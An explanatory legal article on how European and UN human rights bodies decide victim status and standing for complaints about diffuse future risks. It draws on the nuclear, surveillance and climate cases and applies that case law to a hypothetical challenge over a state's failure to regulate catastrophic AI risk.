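# Who can go to court over a state's failure to act on diffuse future risks: victim status, standing and catastrophic AI risk

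## What a court asks before it hears a claim about future harm

Victim status is the requirement that a person who complains to an international human rights body be personally affected by the alleged violation. National courts have similar rules, usually called standing rules. The requirement is easy to meet in an ordinary case, such as when the police beat the applicant or a ministry closed her newspaper. It is much harder to meet when the complaint is that a state has done too little about a danger that everyone shares and that has not yet hurt anyone. Opponents of nuclear tests and nuclear power stations faced this problem decades ago, and climate litigants have since faced it at the European Court of Human Rights. Anyone who asked a court to examine a government's failure to control the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would face it too.

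### The two complaint systems

The European Court of Human Rights, which lawyers call the Strasbourg Court, hears complaints under the *Convention for the Protection of Human Rights and Fundamental Freedoms* (1950), better known as the European Convention on Human Rights. The Convention is a treaty of the Council of Europe, an organisation of European states separate from the European Union. Under Article 1, each state must secure the listed rights to everyone within its jurisdiction. The rights that matter for claims about future harm are the right to life in Article 2 and the right to respect for private and family life and the home in Article 8, which is the basis for much of the Court's environmental case law. Under Article 34, individuals, groups of individuals and non-governmental organisations may complain if they claim to be victims of a breach by a state that has joined the Convention,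 whatever their nationality or place of residence. Under Article 46, states undertake to obey final judgments against them, and the Committee of Ministers, made up of the member governments, supervises whether they do.

The Human Rights Committee is a United Nations body of experts that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a worldwide treaty whose Article 6 protects the right to life. The Committee can hear individual complaints only against states that have also joined the *Optional Protocol to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), which neither the United States nor China has done. Article 1 of the Protocol allows complaints from individuals who are subject to the state's jurisdiction and claim to be victims of a violation by that state. Unlike Article 34, it does not mention organisations, which matters when a group wants to sue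 in its own name. A person may act for others but, according to co-guide.info's *Human Rights Committee*, must supply written consent from each of them or proof that they cannot give it.

The Committee considers complaints in private, on written submissions. It sends the complaint to the state, which has six months to reply in writing, and then forwards its "views" to both sides under Article 5. States do not undertake in the Protocol to follow those views, so a successful complaint carries less legal force than a judgment from Strasbourg.

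### The gates before the merits

Judges decide whether they may hear a complaint (its admissibility) before they decide whether the state has broken the treaty (the merits). Most complaints never reach the merits. The European Court of Human Rights disposed of 39,190 applications in 2020 and declared inadmissible or struck out 37,289 of them, about 95 per cent, according to its *Practical Guide on Admissibility Criteria* (2026). A single judge can reject a plainly inadmissible application, and that decision is final. The others go to a committee of three judges or a Chamber of seven, and a case that raises a serious question of interpretation may go to the Grand Chamber of seventeen.

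Before a court hears a claim about future harm, it checks jurisdiction, exhaustion of domestic remedies, and victim status or standing. Jurisdiction is the link between a state and a person that makes the state answerable for that person's rights. Someone who lives in Lyon is within France's jurisdiction. It is much harder to decide whether someone in Lisbon can hold France to the Convention over emissions from French factories, and the same question arises for any danger that crosses borders.

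Exhaustion of domestic remedies is the duty to try the national courts first. It rests on subsidiarity, the principle that national authorities are primarily responsible for protecting rights and an international body steps in when they fail. Article 35 of the Convention adds a deadline of four months from the final national decision. The Protocol imposes the same duty, with an express exception where national remedies take unreasonably long, and sets no fixed deadline.

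To have victim status, an applicant must show a personal connection to the alleged violation. The Committee's rules of procedure, as reproduced in *The United Nations Human Rights Treaties*, require individuals to sufficiently substantiate their claim to be victims. Strasbourg lawyers distinguish victim status from standing in the narrow sense (*locus standi*), which concerns whether somebody who is not a victim may bring the case for people who are. For example, an association that sues over heatwaves cannot itself suffer from heat, so the question is whether it may represent members who can.

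Both bodies also refuse anonymous and abusive complaints. The Strasbourg court can also reject a complaint because it is manifestly ill-founded or because the applicant has suffered no significant disadvantage. A claimant cannot freely pursue the same matter before both bodies. The Convention bars a complaint that someone has already submitted to another international procedure, unless it contains relevant new information. The Protocol bars the Committee from considering a matter only while another procedure is still examining it.

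The European Court of Human Rights decides victim status at different stages in different cases. As it explained in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), it sometimes treats victim status as a preliminary issue, sometimes considers it together with whether the right applies, and sometimes addresses it only when it reaches the merits. In most cases that pass the first screening, the Court now decides admissibility and merits at the same time. Applicants can therefore wait years to learn that they were not entitled to bring their case.

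That happened to four of the Swiss applicants in *KlimaSeniorinnen*. *Climate Protection Obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights* (Wewerinke-Singh, 2025) traces the case from November 2016, when an association of older women petitioned the Swiss government to cut greenhouse gas emissions faster. The association and four of its members went to the Federal Administrative Court in May 2017 and lost in November 2018 because the judges did not think they were sufficiently affected. The Federal Supreme Court agreed in May 2020. The application reached Strasbourg that November, and the judgment came on 9 April 2024, more than seven years after the first petition. By then, one of the four women, born in 1931, had died.

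The Grand Chamber decided two other climate complaints on the same day. The results below come from the European Court of Human Rights' *Grand Chamber rulings in the climate change cases*.

| Case | Applicants | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* | An association of older Swiss women | Passed on standing; won on the merits (Article 8, and access to a court) |
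| The same case | Four individual members | Failed on victim status |
| *Carême v. France* | A former resident and mayor of Grande-Synthe, a French municipality | Failed on victim status |
| *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* | A group of Portuguese children and young people | Against the 32 other states, failed on jurisdiction; against Portugal, failed on exhaustion |

None of the individual applicants obtained a ruling on the substance. The Portuguese group had not tried the courts of Portugal, whereas the applicants in the other two cases had exhausted their national remedies, as Abel (2025) points out in *The European Court of Human Rights and Climate Change*. Failure to exhaust national remedies is the only failure in the table that applicants could have avoided by acting differently.

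### When inaction is a violation

A person can complain that a government did nothing only because human rights treaties require states to act as well as to hold back. Article 2 of the Convention requires the law to protect everyone's right to life, and the European Court of Human Rights derives from it positive obligations, which are duties to take steps against threats to life, including those from private industry and natural disasters. In *KlimaSeniorinnen* the Court restated the rule that even an uninjured person may be able to rely on Article 2 if a dangerous activity put his or her life at "real and imminent" risk. A risk is real if it is serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable, and imminent if it is close in space and time. This test defines when the state's duty arises, which seems to be a question for the merits, but it also affects access to the court, since a person who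 faces no such risk will struggle to qualify as a victim. The Swiss association won under Article 8, and Abel notes that the judges found it unnecessary to analyse the right to life.

### A danger that singles out no one

A diffuse future risk is a danger that has not yet caused the feared harm and that threatens a whole population rather than particular people. In older environmental cases, such as those about a leaking factory, the source is known and a court can identify the neighbours who breathe the fumes. Greenhouse gases, by contrast, come from countless ordinary activities and harm whole populations through a long chain of effects. But climate change only partly fits the definition, because it is already killing people, and the European Court of Human Rights accepted the evidence that it has increased illness and mortality.

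Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that advanced AI, through misuse, accident or loss of human control, causes mass death or comparable irreversible harm. It fits the definition more closely. No such catastrophe has occurred, and no town or age group is obviously more exposed to it than any other. It resembles the factory more than the climate in one respect, because a fairly small number of companies build the most advanced systems. But a claimant who can name the source still has to explain why she in particular is in danger.

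The difficulty for anyone who wants a court to act in time comes down to four steps:

1. Only victims may complain.
2. A victim must be personally affected.
3. A risk shared by all singles out no one.
4. After an irreversible catastrophe, a remedy comes too late.

If all four hold, nobody can complain before the catastrophe or usefully complain after it, so no individual can challenge a state's most serious failures.

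The treaties themselves allow only victims to complain, and both bodies have understood "victim" to mean someone personally affected. The inference that a risk shared by all singles out no one is easier to challenge. A passenger on a sinking ship is in personal danger however many others are on board. Several organisations and academics who intervened in *KlimaSeniorinnen* argued similarly that an applicant should not lose victim status just because an omission affects virtually the whole population. The European Court of Human Rights did not deny that climate change might put everyone at real risk, but it worried that a test which "could cover virtually anybody" would limit nothing and would let any resident ask judges to change general policy. The inference therefore rests less on logic than on a view of what courts are for, and the judges conceded that too narrow a test would leave obvious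 government failures without any recourse.

Timing matters because the Strasbourg Court describes its role as "reactive rather than proactive". It usually examines violations after they occur, and it accepts claims based on the risk of a future violation only in highly exceptional circumstances. This is tolerable for most wrongs. Close relatives can bring a case over a death, and the Court can award compensation. Such claims would still be possible after a disaster that left courts and survivors in place, and a judgment might make another disaster less likely. But the worst outcomes that people fear from AI might leave no relatives to apply and no state to pay compensation.

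No legal doctrine can make a late remedy timely, so any way out must challenge one or more of the other three premises. Recognising potential victims, people not yet harmed whose risk is concrete enough to count, relaxes the demand for a personal effect by accepting a probable effect instead of an actual one. The Human Rights Committee's imminence test does much the same for a person whose right is about to be impaired. For individuals in climate cases, the Strasbourg Court applies what may be called a high-intensity exposure test, which requires them to be especially exposed to the common danger and to have a pressing need for individual protection. This test answers the claim that a shared risk singles out no one, because some people can be much more exposed to it than others.

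Other devices keep the definition of a victim but relax the rule that only victims may complain. Association standing lets an organisation bring the case for the people at risk. An *actio popularis*, a complaint in the general interest by someone who does not claim to be personally affected, would remove the rule altogether. The Convention excludes it, though some national legal systems allow forms of it. Under Article 33 of the Convention, any member state may refer an alleged breach by another member state to the Court without claiming to be a victim. An applicant who got around the four-step argument could still fail on jurisdiction or exhaustion of domestic remedies, which the argument does not cover. An advisory opinion avoids both requirements because the court answers a legal question from a body entitled to ask it, and no one has to bring a complaint.

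## Direct, indirect and potential victims, and the bar on public-interest complaints in Strasbourg

Article 34 does not define the word "victim". The European Court of Human Rights interprets it independently of national rules on standing and has often warned against applying it rigidly. A person can be a victim without having suffered any damage. The Court has used this flexibility to hear complaints from people who had not yet been prosecuted or extradited, and from people who could not tell whether their telephones were being tapped. It has been much less willing to hear complaints from people who feared a nuclear accident.

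### Who counts as a victim

Suppose a state lets a factory store poisonous gas beside a village. A villager whose lungs the gas has damaged is a direct victim. The widow of a villager who died from the gas is an indirect victim. A healthy villager who can show that the gas will probably leak may be a potential victim. A chemist at the other end of the country is not at risk from the gas but thinks that letting the factory store it breaches the Convention. If he complained to Strasbourg, he would be bringing an *actio popularis*, a complaint made in the public interest.

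In the Court's case law, a direct victim is someone whom the act or omission has personally and actually affected. Usually an official has applied a law to that person or taken a decision about them, but a failure to act can also make someone a direct victim. The state need not have singled the person out. In *Aksu v. Turkey* (2012), a man of Roma origin complained about a book and two dictionaries that he found insulting to Roma people. None of them mentioned him, but the Court accepted that he could claim to be a victim.

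An indirect victim is someone who is harmed by a violation of another person's rights, or who has a valid and personal interest in ending it. The European Court of Human Rights calls this a "ricochet effect". Most indirect victims are close relatives of the direct victim. The category is of little help to people who want a court to act early, because there can be no indirect victim until there is a direct one.

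Some potential victims complain that a general law already affects them, although no official has applied it to them. They qualify if they belong to a class of people whom the law risks affecting directly, or if they must change their behaviour or risk prosecution. Others complain about a violation that may affect them later. The Court recognises them as victims only in rare cases, and they must produce reasonable and convincing evidence that a violation affecting them personally is likely to occur, not just suspicion or conjecture. The Court admits that present and future effects are sometimes hard to tell apart, and it has sometimes applied the same principles to both.

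An applicant must have a link to the harm, whatever kind of victim she claims to be. The retired chemist lacks that link. The European Court of Human Rights explained in *Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978) that individuals cannot challenge a law in the abstract simply because they feel it contravenes the Convention. Nor does general damage to the environment make anyone a victim. In environmental cases, the judges look at how severe the harm or risk is, how long it lasts and, in some cases, how close the applicant lives to its source.

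Most democracies have a similar bar in their own administrative law. The legal scholar Jakob Hohnerlein offers a justification for it in Verfassungsblog's *Who is afraid of actio popularis?* (2024). Citizens help to make the law by voting, speaking and demonstrating alongside others, and suing alone fits badly with that shared activity. But people also need courts to defend the rights they hold, as private persons, against the majority. On this account, the bar keeps out people who want to enforce the law in general, and it does not obviously apply to someone who says that the state has violated her own rights.

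### Laws that force a choice

Jeffrey Dudgeon, a gay man in Belfast, lived under Victorian statutes that made sex between men a crime in Northern Ireland. The police searched his house in 1976 and questioned him about his sexual life, but the authorities decided not to prosecute him. In *Dudgeon v. the United Kingdom* (1981), the Court held that the statutes still continuously and directly affected his private life, because he had to either obey them and give up sexual relationships or break them and become liable to prosecution.

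David Norris, a university lecturer and gay rights campaigner in Dublin, had less evidence that the equivalent Irish laws affected him, because no one had ever investigated him under them. The Irish government objected that his complaint was an *actio popularis*, but the judges in *Norris v. Ireland* (1988) rejected that objection by eight votes to six. They accepted that the risk of prosecution was very small, but the laws were still in force and nothing stopped the authorities from applying them again.

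These cases were mainly about present harm. The applicant was already under pressure to live differently, even though he might never be prosecuted. That is why the Court could accept such a low probability of punishment. The risk was concrete because the law's text covered the applicant's own conduct and obeying it burdened him every day.

The Court applies similar reasoning to people whom a law excludes from something. In *Sejdić and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2009), a Roma man and a Jewish man challenged constitutional rules that reserved the country's presidency for Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs. The Court did not require them to stand for election and be turned away before they could complain. These cases are harder to use in a complaint about inaction. If a government fails to regulate a dangerous technology, there is no command for anyone to obey or break, and usually no rule that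 excludes a definable class of people.

### Surveillance that may touch anyone

In *Klass*, five German lawyers objected to a 1968 statute, the G 10, which allowed the authorities to open mail and listen to telephone calls without always telling the person afterwards. None could show that the authorities had spied on him. The European Commission of Human Rights, which screened applications until 1998, thought it should treat them as if they were victims, since the secrecy of the system made proof impossible. The German government replied that they were asking for a general review of legislation based on a purely hypothetical possibility.

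The European Court of Human Rights sided with the applicants, holding that a person may, under certain conditions, claim to be the victim of a violation that arises from the mere existence of secret measures or of a law permitting them. The conditions depend on the right at stake, the secrecy of the measures and the applicant's connection to them. The German government's agent stated at the hearing that the authorities had never placed any of the applicants under surveillance, but the Court said that this made no difference to their status as victims.

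The Court had two reasons for that result. First, if a state could defeat every complaint by keeping people unaware of what it had done to them, the right to private correspondence would be worth very little. Second, the threat of surveillance already interfered with the rights of everyone who used the post or the telephone, because people who know that someone may be listening communicate less freely. In this second respect, the lawyers resembled Dudgeon. The Court heard their complaint but found the German safeguards adequate and held that there was no violation.

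The case law split after *Klass*, as the European Court of Human Rights recorded in *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015). Some decisions refused to extend *Klass* to everyone who feared that the security services had gathered information about them. These decisions required applicants to show a reasonable likelihood that this had happened, though not to prove it. Other decisions accepted the general threat to all users of a service as sufficient. The Grand Chamber settled on a single approach in *Zakharov*.

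The applicant, Roman Zakharov, was the editor-in-chief of a publishing company and chaired the Glasnost Defence Foundation, an organisation that, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *Secret surveillance in Russia violates the right to privacy*, monitors media freedom in Russia. He complained about a system that gave the security services direct access to mobile telephone calls. Under the approach that the Grand Chamber adopted, the judges examine two matters:

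- **The scope of the law.** The law must be capable of affecting the applicant, either because he belongs to a group at which it is aimed or because it allows the interception of anybody's communications.
- **The remedies at home.** If national law offers no effective remedy to people who suspect surveillance, the applicant does not have to show any risk that the authorities spied on him. If it does offer one, he must show that his personal situation puts him potentially at risk.

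The weaker the remedies in national law, the easier it is to bring a complaint in Strasbourg. The European Court of Human Rights explains in its summary of the case law that widespread suspicion of abuse is harder to justify where people have an effective way to test it. Russian surveillance law could affect any mobile telephone user and gave people no effective remedy, so Zakharov did not need to prove a risk to himself. The Court then examined the legislation in the abstract, which it normally says is not its task, and found a violation of Article 8.

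In these cases, the risk is concrete because a specific system exists, the applicant uses the service it covers, and the state's secrecy prevents him from proving more. The number of other users is irrelevant. The same reasoning might help people who fear other hidden dangers, including those from AI, if a state withholds the information they would need to prove them. But an applicant would still have to identify something comparable to the loss of free communication, which the judges regarded as an interference in its own right.

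### Removal to a country where harm awaits

The clearest example of protection before harm occurs comes from extradition. In the late 1980s, Britain was holding Jens Soering, a young German wanted in Virginia on charges of murdering his girlfriend's parents. The British government had already ordered his surrender. If he was sentenced to death in Virginia, he could expect to spend six to eight years on death row.

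In *Soering v. the United Kingdom* (1989), the Court agreed to rule before Soering was extradited because the suffering he faced was serious and irreparable, and a later judgment could not have protected him. It asked whether there were substantial grounds for believing that he would face a real risk of torture or of inhuman or degrading treatment, which Article 3 of the Convention prohibits. The judges unanimously found that extraditing him would violate that article.

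A jury still had to convict Soering and a judge had to sentence him to death before he would reach death row, so the Court did not demand certainty. The risk was concrete because the British government had decided to extradite one named man, it had only to carry out that decision, and there was evidence of the conditions on death row. The United Kingdom could also remove the danger completely by refusing to extradite him.

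This reasoning gives some support to people who fear an irreversible catastrophe, since the Court treated irreversibility as a reason to act early. It helps them less where the state has taken no decision about the applicant and the harm would follow a long series of events involving many other people. The nuclear cases show how much this can matter.

### Nuclear tests and nuclear power stations

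In June 1995, President Jacques Chirac announced that France would resume nuclear tests in French Polynesia. Nineteen residents complained to Strasbourg that the tests threatened their lives, health and family life. In *Tauira and Others v. France* (1995), the Commission declared the application inadmissible because the applicants were not victims.

The Commission did not rule out complaints about future harm if the applicant produced reasonable and convincing evidence. But invoking the general dangers of nuclear energy was not enough, since many human activities create risks. The applicants had to make an arguable and detailed case that, because the authorities had failed to take adequate precautions, harm was so probable that it amounted to a violation, and the consequences could not be too remote. The Commission was not persuaded that they had made such a case. The following year, the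 UN Human Rights Committee rejected a complaint about the same nuclear tests, *Bordes and Temeharo v. France*.

The Court still applies the test from *Tauira* to future violations. The test seems reasonable, because without some threshold anyone frightened by a newspaper article could bring a case against a government. But it places a heavy burden on people who lack access to the evidence. The French military controlled the test sites and much of the information about them, yet the residents had to show in detail what was wrong with its precautions. In the surveillance cases, the judges had lowered the burden of proof for this kind of reason. One possible explanation for the difference is that surveillance restricts communication even if no one is listening, whereas a nuclear test that releases no radiation causes nearby residents only fear.

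Two later cases, about nuclear power stations in Switzerland, were brought under a different provision, Article 6 of the Convention. It gives people the right to have a court decide disputes over their "civil rights and obligations", which include a right under national law to the protection of one's physical safety. The dispute must be genuine and serious, and its outcome must be directly decisive for the right. The applicants complained that the Swiss government had decided on the operating licences itself and that no national court could review its decision. They did not ask Strasbourg to declare the power stations unlawful under the right to life.

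In *Balmer-Schafroth and Others v. Switzerland* (1997), the applicants lived in villages near the Mühleberg power station, whose operator wanted to extend its licence and raise its output by ten per cent. The Court rejected Switzerland's objection that they were not victims, but held by twelve votes to eight that Article 6 did not apply. It found that they had not shown that the station exposed them personally to a serious, specific and, above all, imminent danger, so the connection between the licence and their physical safety was too weak. Judge Pettiti, dissenting, asked whether people living nearby had to be irradiated before they could have a remedy.

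The Grand Chamber confirmed this approach in *Athanassoglou and Others v. Switzerland* (2000), about the Beznau nuclear power station. It said the applicants seemed to be complaining less about a specific and imminent danger to themselves than about a general danger from all nuclear power plants. The majority thought the applicants were trying to move the final decision about nuclear energy from the government to the courts, and that each state should make that decision through its democratic processes. Five of the seventeen judges dissented.

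In *Balmer-Schafroth*, people living near a Swiss nuclear plant passed the victim-status stage and lost afterwards, although lawyers sometimes cite the Swiss cases as if they showed that such neighbours cannot be victims. The applicants wanted a national court to decide how dangerous the plant was, but they were not entitled to one because they had not already proved the danger. Still, the Article 6 requirement of a personal, specific and imminent danger comes close to the demand in *Tauira*, and a claimant who cannot meet it would probably struggle to qualify as a potential victim under the right to life.

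### Whether a complaint that anyone could bring is an *actio popularis*

The surveillance cases seem to show that a person can be a victim of a measure that could affect almost anyone. Anyone who used a telephone in West Germany could have complained about the G 10, and the Court did not regard the complaint as an *actio popularis*. For climate change, however, the judges feared that almost anyone could complain, so they adopted the high-intensity exposure test. *Climate change litigation and the boundaries of victim Status in ECHR law* (2026) calls the resulting near-exclusion of individuals paradoxical in light of the earlier case law.

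George Letsas, a legal philosopher at University College London, developed the main argument against the Court's position. Anna Lumerding and Melanie Maurer adopt it in Verfassungsblog's *Procedural Rights in Climate Cases Before the ECtHR* (2026). On this view, victim status is non-comparative, meaning that it depends on what the state's conduct does to the applicant, however many others it affects in the same way. Her complaint therefore does not become an *actio popularis* because many others could truthfully make the same one.

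The European Court of Human Rights accepts that a class of potential victims of a general measure may be very broad. In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), a case about the illegal dumping and burning of waste around Naples, it granted standing to individuals from an area with about 2.9 million inhabitants, as ClientEarth's *Victim or not* points out. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court went further in its 2021 climate decision, rejecting the *actio popularis* objection and holding that complainants do not generally have to be affected in a way that distinguishes them from everyone else.

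Sefkow-Werner (2025), in *Consistent Inconsistencies in the ECtHR’s Approach to Victim Status and Locus Standi*, distinguishes between a danger that affects the rights of a great many people, which calls for an assessment of its effects on individuals, and a matter of public concern, which invites an abstract review of policy. Climate change is both, and Sefkow-Werner argues that the Court treated the two ideas as one when it relied on the bar on public-interest complaints (*actio popularis*) to justify a stricter test for victim status. Mayer (2026), in *Victims in Climate Litigation*, is otherwise sceptical about climate victims but agrees that a claim is strictly an *actio popularis* only if someone brings it solely in the public interest, so a rule that let everyone sue as a victim would not create one.

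The best reply concerns the consequences of allowing such complaints, including the caseload, and not the definition of a victim. According to Lumerding and Maurer, the Court allocated 31,800 applications to its judges in 2025. If every resident of a Council of Europe state could complain about the same failure, the Court might have no time for prisoners and the families of the disappeared. Lumerding and Maurer accept that this is a legitimate institutional concern but object to hiding it inside the definition of a victim. Hohnerlein notes that the Court has other ways to protect itself, such as insisting on well-argued complaints and rejecting those that are manifestly ill-founded. It can also deal with many similar claims through one leading case, as it did in *Broniowski v. Poland* (2004), which addressed a problem that affected nearly 80,000 people who had lost property after the Second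 World War.

The other consequence concerns the separation of courts from politics. The European Court of Human Rights stressed that national authorities have direct democratic legitimacy and are in principle better placed than an international court to assess what is needed. This worry deserves more weight than the one about caseload, because filtering out weak applications cannot remove it. Even a strong application may ask judges to rewrite a country's energy policy. A danger to the whole electorate also differs from a danger to a minority that cannot protect itself at the polls, because the electorate can vote for a government that takes the danger seriously.

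Hohnerlein answers that the separation of powers limits what judges may order, whoever brings the case. A court wary of interfering can leave the choice of measures to parliament and ask only whether the state is seriously addressing the problem. *KlimaSeniorinnen* partly supports this. The Court found the four women's complaints inadmissible but ruled on Swiss climate policy at the request of their association. The strict rule for individuals therefore did not stop the Court from addressing the subject, though it did reduce the number of people who could bring a case. Voting is also less help to those who will bear most of the harm but have little say today, and the Court recognised that they are at a disadvantage in the political process.

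Mayer raises a harder problem for individual claimants. The consequences of any wrongful act spread without end, so the law has to require a fairly direct connection between the wrong and the harm. Otherwise almost anyone could claim to be a victim of almost anything. Mayer thinks no individual can establish such a connection with one state's failure to cut emissions, because that failure adds only slightly to a global total whose effects on any one person depend on many other things. The Court is less strict and has left open the possibility that some individual might succeed. Mayer's argument also depends on the harm coming from countless contributions, as it does in climate change, whereas a single reactor or laboratory could cause a disaster.

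The non-comparative argument leaves that requirement in place. If a badly run facility has a one in a hundred chance of killing everyone in a country, each resident faces the same personal risk as a man living next to a leaking gas tank that has a one in a hundred chance of killing him. If Letsas is right, a court that would hear the man's case cannot refuse to hear the residents just because there are so many of them. It can still refuse the man and the residents alike if it considers a risk of one in a hundred too low, or the evidence for it too speculative.

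## When an individual is exposed enough to count as a climate victim

The Strasbourg Court created its high-intensity exposure test in *KlimaSeniorinnen* in April 2024 for individuals who complain that a state is doing too little about climate change. The judges described the threshold as "especially high", and by the end of 2025 nobody had met it.

### The two conditions

The European Court of Human Rights requires an applicant to meet two conditions to show that the state's failures affected her personally and directly. First, her exposure to harm from climate change must be of high intensity, meaning that the consequences of the government's action or inaction for her, or the risk of them, must be significant in level and severity. Second, she must have a pressing need for individual protection because reasonable measures to reduce the harm are absent or inadequate.

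The Court looks at local conditions and the applicant's own vulnerabilities. It also considers what she is complaining about, how probable and how distant the harm is, how it affects her life, health or well-being, how serious it is and how long it lasts, and whether the risk is local or general. The list is open-ended, and the Court did not rank the factors or attach figures to them.

Because risk counts as well as present harm, someone whom climate change has not yet hurt could in principle meet the conditions, though only exceptionally. The first condition concerns how badly the danger affects the applicant, not whether it affects her more than her neighbours. On a literal reading, a whole population could meet it if the danger were severe enough. That reading would fit Letsas's view that the number of other people in the same position is irrelevant. But the Court introduced the conditions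 as "distinguishing criteria", meant to pick some people out of a population in which climate change affects everyone to some degree. It has not explained how it would treat a danger that was severe for everyone.

The test applies only when the applicant objects to general measures that fail to prevent harm to an indefinite number of people. The Court expressly kept its ordinary rules for someone who complains about a specific loss she has already suffered. A family that lost its house in a flood might therefore avoid the test, depending on how it framed its case.

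For everyone else, the result matters a great deal because the judges use similar criteria to decide whether Article 8 applies at all. They also indicated that, once an individual qualifies as a victim, a serious risk of a significant decline in her life expectancy should be enough for the right to life under Article 2 to apply.

### Four women and the Swiss heatwaves

The four individual applicants in *KlimaSeniorinnen* were born between 1931 and 1942, and they complained mainly about heat. Ruth Schaub, the eldest, had a pacemaker. She had collapsed more than once on her balcony and once, on a warm day in August 2015, in her doctor's waiting room. She had also spent time in hospital after a collapse during a heatwave. Marie-Eve Volkoff Peschon, who had cardiovascular problems, told the Court that the thermometer determined how she lived from May to September. On very hot days she stayed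 at home with the blinds down and the air conditioning on, measured her blood pressure and adjusted her medication.

Bruna Molinari had asthma and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. In 2022 a doctor certified that the worsening of her condition was very probably connected with heatwaves caused by climate change. Marie Budry said the heat took away all her energy. She had a certificate for asthma but had never seen a doctor about the heatwaves.

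The European Court of Human Rights accepted that recent Swiss summers had been among the hottest on record and that heatwaves were particularly dangerous for older women. But each woman still had to prove how severely she was affected and that she herself needed protection, because belonging to a vulnerable group was not enough.

The Court accepted that heatwaves had affected the quality of life of Schaub, Volkoff Peschon and Molinari. However, none of them had a critical medical condition whose possible worsening could not be relieved by the adaptation measures available in Switzerland or by reasonable personal adaptation. Budry's claim to victim status failed because she had described nothing beyond what any older woman might feel in a heatwave, and the Court could not connect her asthma with her complaint.

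The reasoning on the first three women is very short. When the judges applied the test, they did not discuss Schaub's hospital stay or say how much worse her condition would have had to be to meet it. The women had also described their restricted lives as part of the harm. Schaub went shopping early to avoid the sun, and Volkoff Peschon gave up recreational activities. Under the Court's approach, such habits could equally suggest that the women were coping and had no pressing need for protection.

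### The former mayor of Grande-Synthe

Damien Carême complained about a danger that lay further in the future but threatened a particular place. From 2001 to July 2019 he was mayor of Grande-Synthe, a town of about 23,000 people on the French coast near Dunkirk. The European Court of Human Rights described his case in *Carême v. France* (2024). In November 2018, on behalf of himself and the town, he asked the French president, prime minister and ecology minister to cut emissions and adapt the country to climate change. None replied. In January 2019 he and the town took the matter to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. He said that his house was less than four kilometres from the sea and that, according to some predictions, it would flood by 2040.

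In November 2020 the Conseil d'État decided that Grande-Synthe could sue and that Carême could not. It found that the Dunkirk area was very highly exposed to climate risk and that the full effects, though they might not arrive until 2030 or 2040, were inevitable unless the state acted quickly. The minister objected that many other towns were in the same position, but the judges replied that this did not weaken the town's interest in suing. The public rapporteur, who gives the Conseil d'État an independent opinion on each case, had observed that nobody knew where Carême would be living in twenty years.

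The town later won in the Conseil d'État, which ordered the government in July 2021 to take further measures to meet its emissions targets, and ordered more in May 2023 (European Court of Human Rights press release, 2024).

Carême gave an address in Grande-Synthe when he applied to the Strasbourg court in January 2021. The judges asked him about it at the hearing in March 2023, and he said he had moved to Brussels after his election to the European Parliament in May 2019. He neither owned nor rented a home in Grande-Synthe. However, he said his brother lived there, he felt attached to the town and he intended to return when his mandate ended.

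The Grand Chamber unanimously declared his application inadmissible. It saw no reason to question the Conseil d'État's view that the risk to him was hypothetical, and it found that none of his remaining links with the town was sufficient:

- He could not rely on respect for his home, because he no longer had one there.
- His brother did not help him either, since adult siblings have no "family life" under Article 8 unless one depends on the other in some additional way.
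- As a former mayor he could not speak for the town. Municipalities are governmental organisations, which cannot complain under Article 34.
- He had developed asthma, but he first mentioned it to the Court in November 2022, so the judges treated it as a new complaint outside the case.

The Court added that almost anyone could have a legitimate reason to feel anxious about the future climate, so if Carême qualified as a victim on that ground, it would be difficult to tell an *actio popularis* from a case in which someone urgently needed protection.

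Carême had moved away, so his case is weak authority on people who still live in threatened towns. But the public rapporteur's point that he might not live in the town in twenty years did not depend on his move to Brussels, and it applies to nearly every resident, because anyone may move before 2040. Flooding was close to certain for the town but uncertain for each resident, and only residents, not the town, can apply to Strasbourg. The Court noted that the town had defended its residents' interests in the French courts, which gives residents some protection in countries whose law allows it. The rapporteur's point would be much weaker for a danger that people could not escape by moving.

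### The individual rulings of 2025

The European Court of Human Rights then made five more rulings on individuals. It decided *Daniela Uricchio against Italy and 31 Others* (2025) and *Elena De Conto against Italy and 32 Others* (2025) on the same day in May. It then decided *Engels and Others v. Germany* (2025), about Germany's climate legislation, and *Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway*, about licences to look for oil and gas in the Barents Sea. In the last case, *Peter Fliegenschnee and Others against Austria* (2025), the applicants wanted a minister to ban the sale of fossil fuels.

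| Case | Who | Claimed harm | Evidence | Reason for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Uricchio* | A woman from southern Italy, born in 2002 | Allergies, rashes and breathing problems in the heat; anxiety and nightmares after a flood in 2019 | Three extracts from a weather website and a press article | No medical documents, so no proof of the conditions or of a link with climate change |
| *De Conto* | A woman from northern Italy, born in 2000 | Severe anxiety about storms, floods and a hotter future | Press articles about a storm in 2018; medical reports from 2016 and 2017 | The reports did not mention severe anxiety or connect her conditions with climate change |
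| *Engels* | Nine Germans, born between 1997 and 2008 | Health risks from heat, air pollution, ultraviolet rays, contaminated lake water and floods | Descriptions of the risks where they lived | Claims too general; no specific vulnerability; no critical condition that adaptation could not alleviate |
| *Greenpeace Nordic* | Six young people | Effects on health and well-being, including climate anxiety | No individual medical certificates of climate anxiety or its severity | No serious individual effect that adaptation in Norway could not reasonably mitigate |
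| *Fliegenschnee* | A man born in 1940 | Danger to life and health because of heart disease, an earlier heart attack and a pulmonary infarction | None for these conditions | Failed to prove his vulnerability |
| *Fliegenschnee* | A woman born in 1997 | Many more years of exposure because of her youth | None about effects on her personally | Youth alone was insufficient |
| *Fliegenschnee* | A farmer born in 1963 | Crop losses from drought | None about effects on her personally | No particular vulnerability; no proof of likely damage to her property |

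The two Italian applicants had also sued most other Council of Europe states, but those complaints failed on jurisdiction, leaving only Italy. Their right-to-life complaints failed because nothing indicated that the flood or the storm had endangered their lives. The Court contrasted their cases with earlier ones from Russia, in which a flood and mudslides had endangered lives. In *Greenpeace Nordic*, the organisations that applied alongside the young people did obtain standing.

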